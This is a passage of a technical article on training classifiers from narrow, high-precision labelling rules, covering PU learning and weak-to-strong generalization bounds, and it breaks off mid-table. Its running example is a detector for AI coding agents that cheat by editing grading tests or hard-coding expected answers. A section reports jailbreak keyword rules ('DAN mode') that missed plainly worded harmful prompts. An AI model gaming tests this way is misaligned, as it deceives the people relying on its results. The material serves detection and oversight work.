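# Training classifiers on labels from narrow, high-precision rules

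## How rules become training labels

Weak supervision is a family of methods for training a classifier without labelling its training data by hand. People who know the subject write rules, run them over a large unlabelled collection, and train a classifier on the resulting labels. A rule is any hand-written test that either labels a case or leaves it unlabelled, such as a word list, a pattern of characters, or a check on whether some file changed. Once an expert has written a rule, using it to label a million cases takes little more effort than labelling a hundred.

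Many of these rules are narrow on purpose. A rule that fires only when it is almost certainly right gives clean labels to a few cases and no label to the rest. A classifier trained on those few labels sometimes goes on to find cases that the rule misses, and sometimes it only learns the rule over again. The difference matters most at the rule's blind spots, the kinds of true positive that it systematically fails to match, since finding those is usually the reason for training a classifier at all. (To find what the rule already matches, one can just run the rule.)

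### The procedure

*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) traces the idea to distant supervision, in which researchers labelled data with a single heuristic and assumed that its labels contained no errors. At Stanford, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, presented a complete system that takes many rules at once and lets them disagree. The usual steps are these:

1. Someone who knows the subject writes rules, usually with a small sample of cases at hand for ideas.
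2. A program runs every rule on every case in a large unlabelled collection. On each case a rule returns a label or abstains.
3. The program collects these weak labels (weak because they come from rules and may be wrong) and, where several rules voted on the same case, merges their votes into one.
4. A learning algorithm trains a classifier, the detector, on the weak labels. The detector's input is richer than what the rules use: the full text of a document, say, where a rule tests for one word.
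5. The detector scores every case, including those on which no rule fired, and people check its output on a separate sample against gold labels, meaning careful human or expert judgements that count as the truth.

A rule can use very little information. One task in the Snorkel project was to find statements in biomedical papers that a chemical causes a disease. One rule for this task checks whether the word "causes" appears between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. If it does, the rule labels the case true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease comes first. If the word is absent, the rule abstains rather than labelling the case negative, because a sentence without "causes" may well report that a drug made somebody ill.

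*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) counts not only hand-written rules but also knowledge-base lookups, the outputs of existing models and the answers of individual crowd workers as sources of training labels. Hand-written rules have an advantage over the other sources because anyone can read them and tell in advance what they will match and, with some imagination, what they won't.

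The detector can do more than copy the rules only if its input includes features the rules don't use. For example, a sentence that contains "causes" may also contain "after administration of" or "presenting as", and those phrases also appear in sentences without "causes". Ratner and colleagues give this as the intuition for why more unlabelled data helps, since it exposes the detector to more features that occur together with the ones in the rules.

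### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, AI agents cheat in 500 of 10,000 transcripts of programming tasks. A rule flags a transcript when the agent has edited the test file used to grade its work. The rule flags 100 transcripts. The agent cheated in 95 of them, and in the other five the user had asked for the edit.

| | Agent cheats | Agent does not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
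| Rule fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Rule abstains | 405 | 9,495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, here 95 / 100, or 95%. Recall is the share of all actual positives that the rule flags, here 95 / 500, or 19%. Coverage is the share of all cases that the rules label, positive or negative, here 100 / 10,000, or 1%, with this one rule.

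Precision is easy to check by reading the 100 flagged transcripts. Recall is harder to check because it requires looking for missed cheating among the 9,900 unmatched transcripts (those on which no rule for the behaviour fired). About one in 24 of these shows cheating, so a random sample of 200 would contain around eight examples.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is close to useless when positives are this rare. If every abstention counts as a "no", the rule is 95.9% accurate, but a classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same problem with two sets of 20 cases. Accuracy is 0.6 on both, but precision is 0.6 on the set that is half positive and 0.33 on the set that is a quarter positive.

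Most detectors output a score, and researchers often summarise the scores with the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means positives tend to score lower than negatives. The test-file rule, scored as 1 when it fires and 0 when it abstains, has an AUC of about 0.59 if ties count as half.

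The AUC does not depend on how rare the positives are, so a detector can have a high AUC but low precision. One that catches 80% of the cheating transcripts while flagging 5% of the honest ones would normally have an AUC of roughly 0.9. If 500 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, it would flag 875, 475 of them wrongly, for a precision of 46%.

### What to do with the unmatched cases

The rule has labelled 1% of the collection, and somebody has to decide how to treat the other 99%. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) give two possible reasons why a case has no label. It may be a negative, or it may be a positive that the labelling process did not select. Nothing attached to the individual case shows which reason applies.

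One option is to leave out the unmatched cases, which *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 22 datasets, describes as common practice. This adds no new false labels, but it discards most of the data. In the example, the rule can only flag cheating, so the training set would consist of 100 positives and no negatives. Leaving cases out therefore requires rules that vote both ways, as the "causes" rule does. *WRENCH* advises against it because COSINE, a training method that also learns from provisional labels it generates for the unmatched cases, gave the best result on most of the benchmark's text classification datasets.

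Another option is to label every unmatched case negative. Bekker and Davis list this as the most naive assumption, known in work on knowledge bases as the closed-world assumption. They add that people often make it anyway because it lets them use any standard learning algorithm. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls it the naive method.

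In the transcript example the naive method looks better than it is. Of the 9,900 negative labels, 405 are wrong, which is 4.1%, a lower error rate than the 5% among the positive labels. Yet those 405 transcripts are 81% of all the cheating in the collection. For every cheating transcript with the correct label, the training data contains more than four with the opposite label. The error rate looks small only because honest transcripts are so numerous. (False negative labels tend to lower the detector's scores, and whether they also spoil the ranking depends on which positives the rule happened to match.)

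The remaining option is to write a second conservative rule that picks out negatives. *Learning Extraction Patterns for Subjective Expressions* (Riloff and Wiebe, 2003) used one rule to label opinionated sentences and another to label factual ones, and left all other sentences unlabelled. This keeps most false negatives out of the training set, but the few that remain can do a lot of harm if they are all of one kind.

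Suppose a second rule labels a transcript "honest" when the agent edited only the file it was told to edit. The rule labels 4,000 transcripts, 40 of them wrongly, so its precision is 99%. Suppose also that in all 40, the agent cheated by writing the expected answers into its program instead of computing them, so the tests passed. The detector then trains on 40 examples of hard-coded answers labeled "honest", and the test-file rule may supply none labeled "cheating".

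Researchers have also automated the search for negatives. Bekker and Davis describe a method that hides some of the labelled positives among the unlabelled cases as "spies", trains a classifier with all the unlabelled cases counted as negative, and then accepts as reliable negatives only the cases that score below every spy. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) uses clustering for the same purpose. ("PU" stands for positive and unlabelled, and "non-SCAR" means that the labelled positives are not a random sample of all positives.)

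Bekker and Davis state that such two-step methods assume all positives are similar to the labelled ones. This is a strong assumption when the labels come from a narrow rule. Every spy in the transcript example would come from the flagged transcripts, so every spy would involve an edited test file. A transcript with hard-coded answers and untouched tests could easily score below all the spies and be treated as a reliable negative in training. The problem can also arise without keyword rules. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that labelled positives may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

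### Combining several rules

Most projects use more than one rule, and the rules conflict. The simplest solution is a majority vote among the rules that did not abstain. Snorkel instead uses the rules' agreements and disagreements to estimate how accurate each rule is, without any gold labels. It treats the true label as a hidden variable and looks for the accuracies that make the observed votes most likely. Each case then gets a probability as its label, and uncertain labels count for less in training. Ratner and colleagues report that this improved final performance by 5.81% over unweighted votes. The estimates can be badly wrong when rules duplicate one another. In their extreme example, five rules always vote alike and are right half the time, while five independent rules are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all the rules are independent estimates that the duplicates are 100%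 accurate and the other five are 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore also searches for correlated pairs, and *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) still lists both methods that assume independence and methods that model the dependence. The choice of method often matters less for narrow rules, because few cases receive more than one vote, and no weighting of votes helps with a case on which every rule abstained. In WRENCH, Zhang and colleagues found majority vote to be one of the two combination methods most worth trying for classification.

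### What it means for a rule to miss a behaviour

The claim that a detector "finds behaviour the rules miss" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The detector may find an instance that the rules missed, though it is of the kind they were written to find. Ratner and colleagues give an example from their biomedical task, the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 of their rules abstained on whether magnesium caused the disease, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels correctly marked the claim as true. This is a single case, chosen by the people who built the system, but it shows that a classifier can find an instance its rules missed. A similar case among the transcripts would be an agent that rewrites the tests through a script, so that the file check doesn't register the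 edit.

Detecting a kind of positive that never appears among the labelled positives is harder. If the test-file rule never fires on hard-coded answers, no training example labels them as cheating. The detector can catch them only through something they share with edited tests, perhaps a remark by the agent that it cannot get the tests to pass. If all the unmatched cases were used as negatives, any hard-coded answers among them also train the detector to classify such answers as not cheating.

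A detector trained on programming transcripts may also have to work on agents that book travel or answer customers, where the same kind of cheating leaves different traces and honest work looks different too. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) addresses a version of this problem in which the positives seen in use may differ from those labelled for training. Its method needs unlabelled cases from both settings, so someone has to collect new cases after the setting changes.

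A precise rule can completely miss a closely related kind of case, as a recent security study illustrates. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) generated detection rules for attacks on language models from a library of templates. (A SIEM is the system a company's security team uses to search its logs.) The original keyword rules looked for phrases such as "DAN mode" and "developer mode", which are used in jailbreaks, the tricks people use to talk a model out of its restrictions. These rules raised no false alarms on 100 benign chat prompts. Every rule tested fired on log lines that Maiorano built from the rules' own keywords, but this confirmed only that the software worked.

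Maiorano then ran the jailbreak rules on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and they matched none. The prompts ask for harmful things in plain prose, such as a guide to identity theft, and contain no jailbreak wording. A person would probably call both these prompts and jailbreaks attacks on a language model, but the two share almost no surface features. Maiorano trained no detector on these rules, so the result concerns only the labels. The naive method would have labeled all 50 prompts negative because no rule matched them.

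Widening the rules caught more prompts but also flagged some benign ones. Maiorano added 19 terms for harmful topics and two patterns that pair an action verb with a harmful object. With these additions, a prototype caught 31 of the 50 prompts and flagged 4 of 26 benign ones, including a request to discuss the history of computer viruses. The 31 probably overstates how well the rules would do on new prompts, since Maiorano widened them after seeing them fail on the same 50. In a live log-search system, where a conversion problem weakened the patterns, the wider rules matched 15 of the 50. On HarmBench, a second collection with a broader range of harmful requests, they matched 7 of 50.

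## Theory: how a detector can do better than its rules

A detector trained on a rule's labels may do no better than the rule. A rule is a fixed function of its input, so it always gives the same transcript the same label, or always gives it none. A detector flexible enough to fit its training labels perfectly can do so by computing that function. It would then repeat every mistake the rule makes on the covered cases (those with a weak label) and learn nothing useful about the uncovered ones, on which every rule abstained.

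Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to explain why this often doesn't happen. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a model becomes more accurate than the weaker source of its labels. They separate two effects: label correction, where the detector is more accurate than its weak labels on the cases the rules cover, and coverage expansion, where it is accurate on the cases they don't cover. Either can occur without the other, so each has its own mathematical bound.

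### How a detector ends up copying its rule

The running example is a film-review classifier trained on labels from two one-word rules. The rules label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and they leave all other reviews unlabeled.

Suppose the detector is a word-count model, which gives every word in the language a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can fit the weak labels perfectly with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on all other words. Since the training error is then zero, the model has no reason to give any weight to "dull" or "moving". (A penalty on large weights would change this, because spreading the weight over many words becomes cheaper than putting it all on two.)

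Now suppose the detector is a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. A pretrained language model, here SentenceBERT, turns each review into a list of several hundred numbers that reflect its overall meaning, and the classifier gives a weight to each number. No single number stands for the word "incredible", so the classifier can't easily isolate it. Instead, it picks up what reviews with "incredible" tend to have in common, which is mostly that the writer liked the film. That is also true of many uncovered reviews. Deleting the trigger words from the training text is a cruder way to keep the classifier from relying on them.

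A rule's errors follow a pattern. For example, a rule that labels every review containing "incredible" as positive will always mislabel a review that calls a film "an incredible burden". The usual theory of learning from noisy labels doesn't cover such errors, because it typically assumes that a random process flips labels, which leaves no pattern in the errors for a classifier to learn.

Earlier bounds for weak supervision are no better. Lang and colleagues applied a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues to the film example. If the rules are wrong on a share α of the covered reviews, the detector's error over all reviews is at most 4α(1 − α) times the coverage, plus the entire uncovered share. With 6% coverage and α = 0.2, the bound is 98%, while tossing a coin would give an error of 50%. Another result, from work on self-training, applies only if the rules cover at least two thirds of the cases,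 so it can't be used for narrow rules.

### Two independent views

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998), a much older paper, describes an ideal situation in which the detector can't copy the rule at all. Each example has two separate descriptions, or views. A web page, for instance, has the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" probably points to a faculty member's page, so one can treat the pages behind such links as probable positives and train a classifier on the words of those pages. That classifier can then label pages to train another classifier that reads the links.

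With hand-written rules, the rule uses one view and the detector uses the other, an arrangement that some medical systems approximate by having the rules read a different source from the detector. But hiding the trigger from the detector isn't enough for the theory to work. Blum and Mitchell also assume that the views are conditionally independent: once the class of a page is known, its links carry no further information about its words. Faculty pages behind "my advisor" links then read like a random sample of all faculty pages. The rule's mistakes look random to the detector as well, and learning despite random mistakes is a solved problem for many kinds of classifier. For these, they proved that unlabelled data can raise any weakly useful predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy. (Weakly useful means that it fires on a non-negligible share of cases and that its firing makes a positive noticeably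 more likely.)

The arithmetic behind this is short. Take one class, say the cheating transcripts, and suppose that a share α of its covered cases have the wrong weak label. Let e be the detector's true error rate on the class, and d the rate at which it disagrees with the weak labels. With two possible labels, the detector disagrees when exactly one of the two is wrong. If their mistakes are independent,

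d = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α, and therefore e = (d − α) / (1 − 2α).

With α = 0.05 and d = 0.08, the detector's error is 0.03 / 0.9, or 3.3%. Because of independence, its error on the uncovered cases is the same. A perfect detector would disagree with the 5% of labels that are wrong, and no detector limited to its own view could disagree with fewer.

Blum and Mitchell doubted the independence assumption. It is a somewhat plausible starting point because different people write a page and the links to it. However, they noted that under this assumption the unlabelled data would nearly determine the correct classification. Apart from calling everything positive or everything negative, the only classifications consistent with the data would be the true one and its exact reverse. Real collections rarely satisfy the assumption. In the transcript example, one view could be the list of changed files and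 the other the agent's written remarks. Agents that edit the tests probably write about the tests more than agents that hard-code answers do, so the flagged transcripts are not a random sample of cheating, even for a detector that never sees the file list.

The same paper also gives a looser account that doesn't require independence. Two cases are connected if they share a view, as two web pages with identical text do. Connected cases must have the same class, so one label determines the class of every case in a group linked by a chain of connections. A learner that relies only on these connections can't classify a group that contains no labelled case. A narrow rule doesn't select cases at random, so it can leave the same group unlabelled no matter how much data it runs on.

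### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The bounds of Lang and colleagues generalise this picture. Every case has a neighbourhood, a set of other cases that count as close to it. For text this could be the fluent paraphrases of a passage, or all passages within some distance in an embedding. A detector is robust at a case if it gives the neighbours the same label as the case itself. (The strict version requires this of all neighbours. They also prove a version that requires it only of most, under a stronger expansion condition, since detectors rarely pass the strict test.)

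Suppose a detector wrongly calls 10% of the uncovered cheating transcripts honest, and that the neighbours of those transcripts include 8% of the covered cheating transcripts that the rules labelled correctly. If the detector is robust, it also calls these neighbours honest, which contradicts their weak label of "cheating". Mistakes on the uncovered transcripts, which have no labels to train on, therefore lead to disagreements with the weak labels used in training. A detector that fits those labels well can't be making many mistakes of this kind.

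Expansion is the property that makes the argument work, namely that any large set of possible mistakes has many correctly labelled neighbours. The bound for uncovered cases applies to one class at a time and uses five quantities:

- α is the share of the class's covered cases that have the wrong weak label. It must be above 0 and below one half.
- d is the share of the class's covered cases on which the detector disagrees with the weak label.
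- r is the share of the class's uncovered cases at which the detector is not robust.
- c is the amount of expansion. If a set of mistakes makes up some share of the uncovered cases, its neighbours make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled covered cases.
- q is a size limit. Sets of mistakes that make up no more than a share q of the uncovered cases don't have to expand.

If d + r is less than c(1 − q − α), then

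error on uncovered cases ≤ (1 + α / (1 − 2α)) × r + max(q, (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

The theorem also requires that the detector's correct answers on uncovered cases expand in the same way to the covered cases with wrong labels. Roughly, this means uncovered cases have the usual mix of correctly and wrongly labelled neighbours. Without this condition, Lang and colleagues prove a looser bound, r + max(q, d / (c(1 − α))).

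With α = 0.05 and d = 0.08 as before, and c = 0.8, q = 0.02 and r = 0.02, the condition holds because 0.10 is less than 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744. The term for non-robust cases is 1.056 × 0.02 = 0.021, and the other term is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.056. They add up to 0.077, so although the detector trained on none of the uncovered cases in the class, it is wrong on at most 7.7% of them.

Everything except c stays fixed in this table:

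| Expansion c | Bound on uncovered error | Looser bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 18.8% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | 41.0% | 44.1% |
| 0.1 | none, condition fails | 86.2% |

With c = 0.1, the right side of the condition is 0.093, less than the required 0.10, so the main theorem gives no guarantee. The looser bound still applies but is not useful. The accuracy of the weak labels and how well the detector fits them are the same in every row. With full expansion, no exempt sets and no non-robust cases, the main bound becomes the co-training formula and gives 3.3% again.

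The bound for label correction has a similar form:

error on covered cases ≤ (2α / (1 − 2α)) × r + d + α(1 − 3c/2).

Here r refers to covered cases, and c measures how far the detector's correct answers on correctly labelled cases expand to the wrongly labelled ones. With the same numbers the bound is 7.2%, and a tighter form in the appendix gives 5.5%. Both are above the weak labels' 5% error, so neither guarantees that the detector corrects any labels. If the disagreement d fell to 0.06, the tighter form would give 3.4%, and the detector would be provably better than its labels. Lower disagreement improves the bound, even though correcting labels requires disagreeing with them, because a robust detector can't reproduce the wrong labels without also going wrong on their correctly labelled neighbours. If it disagrees with few labels overall, most of the disagreements must therefore be corrections.

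A detector that copies its rule is not robust. The two-word model from the film example has d = 0, but its answer can change whenever a paraphrase drops "incredible". It is therefore non-robust at many reviews, which makes r large and the bound useless.

α is easy to underestimate for precise rules, because it is the share of wrong labels among a class's covered transcripts, not among the transcripts a rule flags. The test-file rule alone doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It never labels a transcript honest, so every honest transcript it covers is mislabeled, and α for the honest class is 1. Adding the rule that labels 4,000 transcripts honest, 40 of them wrongly, fixes this. If no transcript triggers both rules, they together cover 135 cheating transcripts, of which 95 are labeled correctly and 40 wrongly. α for the cheating class is therefore about 30%, although the two rules have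 precisions of 95% and 99%.

### Blind spots as regions without labelled neighbours

In this account, a blind spot is a region of true positives without enough correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose hard-coded answers make up 30% of the uncovered cheating transcripts, and none of them is a neighbour of a transcript that the test-file rule flagged. A detector could then call all of them honest without disagreeing with any correct label. This set of mistakes doesn't expand, so the theorem can apply only if the set is small enough to be exempt, which requires q to be at least 0.30. The bound is never lower than q, so a detector could miss the entire blind spot and still satisfy the bound, whatever the other numbers are.

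The second rule labelled 40 hard-coded transcripts honest, which makes this worse because a robust detector that fits those labels will repeat the mistake on nearby transcripts that no rule covers.

Which of a rule's blind spots the detector inherits depends on the type of detector as well as the rule, because expansion has to hold only for sets of mistakes that a detector of that type could make. If an embedding represents hard-coded answers and edited tests almost identically, no linear classifier on that embedding can be right about one and wrong about the other, so labels for edited tests are enough. The classifier can treat them differently if the embedding separates them cleanly.

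Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) built on these bounds in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* to study what kind of data provides the necessary neighbours. In their model, a case can contain an easy pattern, which the source of the labels can use, a hard pattern, which only the detector can use, or both. With a narrow rule, the easy pattern is the trigger. The detector can learn the hard pattern only from cases that contain both, because these have mostly correct labels. It then applies what it learned to cases with only the hard pattern.

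The number of these overlapping cases limits how well the detector can learn the hard pattern. Suppose 20 of the 95 correctly flagged transcripts also contain a remark that the agent cannot get the tests to pass. The detector then has 20 examples from which to learn that such remarks go with cheating. Another million transcripts would help only by adding overlaps. In a synthetic experiment, Shin and colleagues found that with very few overlaps the detector may fail to learn the hard pattern and may even get worse on the easy one. As overlaps increase, accuracy rises steeply and then approaches that of a model trained on true labels. In their experiments on real data, which included labels merged from several weak sources, gains also rose with the share of overlapping cases.

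Making a rule stricter can weaken the guarantee on the cases it doesn't cover. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes that when weak labels are filtered by confidence, a higher threshold shrinks the covered set and enlarges the uncovered one, and the shift between them can break the expansion assumption. The same should apply to narrowing a rule. Suppose a stricter rule lowers α from 0.05 to 0.01 and d from 0.08 to 0.04, but also reduces c from 0.8 to 0.3 because the remaining flagged cases are all alike. The bound on uncovered error then rises from 7.7% to 14.6%, even though the labels are more accurate. *DC-W2S* (2026) extends the label-correction bound to labels with graded reliability weights, so doubtful labels can be given less weight instead of being dropped.

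### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on the film example, using the IMDb collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half positive and half negative. The rules counted "incredible" and "horrible", labeled each review according to the more frequent word, and abstained on ties. They covered 6% of the reviews.

The word-count model behaved as the copying argument predicts. On the covered reviews, its accuracy exactly matched the rules' accuracy. It classified every uncovered review as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The same kind of model trained on gold labels reached 84.9%, so it was capable of learning the task, but fitting the weak labels did not require it to. The linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings reached 81.8% with the same weak labels and 89.4% with gold labels.

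For the embedding classifier they trained five times on different samples of the covered reviews. The errors below are from the worst of the five runs, next to the values of the bounds:

| | Weak-label error | Detector error, covered | Bound, covered | Detector error, uncovered | Bound, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% | 33% |

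Coverage expansion occurred in both classes. Label correction clearly occurred only for negative reviews, and the bounds predicted this difference. On average over the five runs, the detector was right on 69.1% of covered positive reviews and the rules on 67.1%, but the runs varied by more than that. (The average error on covered negative reviews was 4.5%, which is higher than the 4% given as the worst case, so one of these figures is presumably a slip.)

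To measure expansion, they needed actual neighbours, so they generated paraphrases of covered reviews with a language model barred from using either trigger word. They then had GPT-4 rewrite some of these paraphrases with the opposite word. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". For each trained detector, they measured how far its mistakes or correct answers expanded through these paraphrases, and they kept the lowest of the five values. That value is probably higher than the true minimum over all possible detectors, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently.

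The bigger problem is that the paper's computed bounds leave out the term for non-robust cases, which distinguishes a detector that learns from one that copies its rules. For uncovered negative reviews, the measured expansion to correctly labelled reviews was only 0.16. At that value, the theorem applies only if the detector is non-robust on fewer than about 2% of these reviews, and the paper doesn't report this rate. The bounds were above the actual errors in every cell, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the theorem's conditions held.

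The setting is also easier than most in which narrow rules are used, because both classes are common and each has a rule. The rules are narrow but not precise. By the paper's rounded figures, "incredible" is right about three quarters of the time and "horrible" perhaps 85%. The 29% error on uncovered positive reviews is an average, and nobody checked whether the errors came from one kind of review, such as dry or ironic praise, or were spread over all of them. So this experiment is decent evidence that a detector can avoid copying its rules, but hardly any evidence about blind spots.

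### Which mistakes the detector inherits

Most of the newer theory concerns one model trained on another's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which gave the idea its name, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on labels from smaller ones. With plain fine-tuning, the large model's rate of agreement with its supervisor was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the large model was copying some of the mistakes. Agreement fell as the size gap between the models grew. The supervisor in this work usually labels every training case, so the results bear directly on label correction but only indirectly on blind spots.

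Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for linear learners and squared error, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 6 if it can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error, and 3 if it can't. If the same holds for rules, precision is a poor guide to which rules to train on, because a rule with many haphazard mistakes can train a better classifier than one with fewer mistakes that are all of one recognisable kind.

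A related line of work measures the student's gain by its misfit, the remaining distance between its predictions and its training labels. In the simplest case that Li and Cai consider, with a single supervisor and a student that could represent the truth exactly, the gain equals the misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) proves misfit inequalities without assuming that the student can represent the truth. These results are compatible with the bounds above, which get better as disagreement falls, because the useful misfit is what remains once the student has fitted its labels as well as it can, like the 5% that remained for the perfect detector under co-training.

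A student can avoid fitting its teacher's mistakes without having a better representation. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression with a student exactly as capable as its teacher. The student does better than the teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because it lacks signal with too few and inherits the teacher's noise with too many. This qualifies the Snorkel project's intuition that more unlabelled data helps. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student is deliberately weaker than the teacher, with fewer training steps, and this handicap filters out the teacher's noise.

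Too much training can have the same effect as too many labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image-type networks and found that when data is abundant, label correction appears early in training and further training can undo it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar danger for pretrained students. In its setting, the student already has the difficult general skills from pretraining, and the teacher supplies only the easier, task-specific part. Excessive training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the difficult part. The film example fits this description fairly well, because the rules indicate which distinction to draw and the embedding already contains most of the information the detector needs to draw it.

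The gains can be large in favourable conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that, for one family of simple networks, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

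*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is probably the closest of these studies to the problem of blind spots. Liu, Dong and Lei analyse teachers and unlabelled collections in which some group of cases is under-represented, so that a feature common in the majority can pass for the real signal. A trigger word can be such a feature, and the cases in a blind spot can be the minority group. To remedy failures, they retrain the student on the cases it is most confident about, which gave consistent improvements across several benchmarks without group labels. Retraining seems less likely to help when the detector is confidently wrong about the minority, which can happen if the rules supply wrong labels there.

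Unlabelled data can't show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same cases, weak labels and trained students, but different true labels. A student trained on one supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Without gold labels, no procedure can tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them it will be right no more than half the time. Some gold labels are therefore necessary, though perhaps not many. In their setting, the number needed to choose among supervisors grows with the number of supervisors but not with the size of the student's representation.

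## Theory: what happens when unmatched cases are labelled negative

The bounds in the previous section need at least one rule that picks out negatives. Many projects lack one and label every unmatched case negative instead. We can then work out fairly exactly what the detector learns.

The mathematics comes from learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning, a field that developed in the early 2000s for datasets in which some positives are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Medical records are a standard example because they list only diagnosed diseases and, as Bekker and Davis point out, many people with diabetes are undiagnosed. A high-precision rule produces the same kind of data, except for a few false positives.

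### What the detector estimates

Let x be the features that the detector sees, and p(x) the chance that a case with those features is positive. Let e(x) be the chance that the rule fires on such a case if it is positive. The literature calls e(x) the propensity score, but for a rule it is simply the catch rate. If the rule never fires on negatives, it fires on x only when the case is positive and the rule catches it, so

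chance that the rule fires on x = e(x) × p(x).

When unmatched cases are labelled negative, the classifier learns to predict whether the rule fires, because that is all the labels record. With enough data and a standard loss function, its score approaches e(x) × p(x), where p(x) is the probability that a case with features x is positive and e(x) is the probability that the rule catches such a case if it is positive. A low score can therefore mean that the case is probably negative or that the rule rarely catches positives like it.

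If x includes which files the agent changed, e(x) is 1 for cheating transcripts with an edited test file and 0 for all other cheating, so the product reproduces the rule, as in the copying argument. The rest of this section assumes that x doesn't fully determine whether the rule fired.

False alarms add a second term, the chance that the case is negative times the chance that the rule fires on a negative like it. The test-file rule fires on 5 of 9,500 honest transcripts, so this term is tiny on average. But it isn't tiny for transcripts in which the user asked for the edit, as in all five false alarms, and a detector that can recognise such requests may well learn to score those transcripts high.

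### When the catch rate is constant

Suppose the rule catches every sort of positive equally often, so that e(x) is a constant c. The detector's score is then c × p(x). Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, concluded that the detector still ranks cases correctly, although most of the positives in its training data are labelled negative, because multiplying every probability by the same number doesn't change their order. They also concluded that dividing the score by c gives back the probability.

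In the transcript example the rule catches 95 of 500 cheating transcripts, so c is 0.19. No score should exceed 0.19, and a score of 0.095 means a probability of 0.5. Anyone who applies the usual cut-off of 0.5 to the raw scores will flag nothing at all, which looks like a failed detector but is only a wrong threshold. (If the rule is known to have abstained on that transcript, the probability falls a little, to 0.81 × 0.5 / 0.905, or about 0.45.)

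In practice c is unknown, so Elkan and Noto estimate it as the detector's average score on held-out flagged cases. The derivation assumes that the features of those cases leave no doubt that they are positive. If the features of the flagged transcripts indicate only an 80% chance of cheating on average, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152, and the implied number of cheating transcripts is 95 / 0.152 = 625 instead of 500.

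Their main test used protein records. The labelled positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database, and the unlabelled cases were 4,906 records from a general one, including 348 positives that the team had already identified by hand. A classifier trained with all the unlabelled records as negatives had an AUC of 0.9895, against 0.9912 for one trained on the full labels. It must have ranked the unlabelled positives better than chance, because ranking those 348 at random would have lowered the AUC to 0.94 or less. But this was a fairly easy test, because 88% of the positives had labels, compared with 19% in the transcript example.

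Most hand-written rules probably don't have a constant catch rate, because a rule looks for one particular trace and some positives are more likely than others to leave it. Elkan and Noto restate the condition as independence, meaning that whether a positive case has a label is unrelated to its features. Some systems that use "anchor" variables in medical records rely on the same condition. Blum and Mitchell made this assumption about their two views, for negatives as well as positives, and then doubted it.

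Bekker and Davis show that the ranking is still correct under the weaker condition that the catch rate e(x) rises with p(x), so that the rule catches obvious positives more often than borderline ones. For example, a case with p = 0.9 and e = 0.4 scores 0.36, and one with p = 0.5 and e = 0.1 scores 0.05. The order is right, but no single constant converts both scores back to probabilities.

### When the rule never catches one kind

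Now suppose the agent edits the tests in 250 of the 500 cheating transcripts and hard-codes the expected answers in the other 250. The rule catches 95 of the transcripts with edited tests and none of those with hard-coded answers. Its overall catch rate is still 0.19, but e is 0.38 for edited tests and 0 for hard-coded answers.

| Transcript | Chance of cheating | Catch rate | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
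| Certainly edited tests | 100% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
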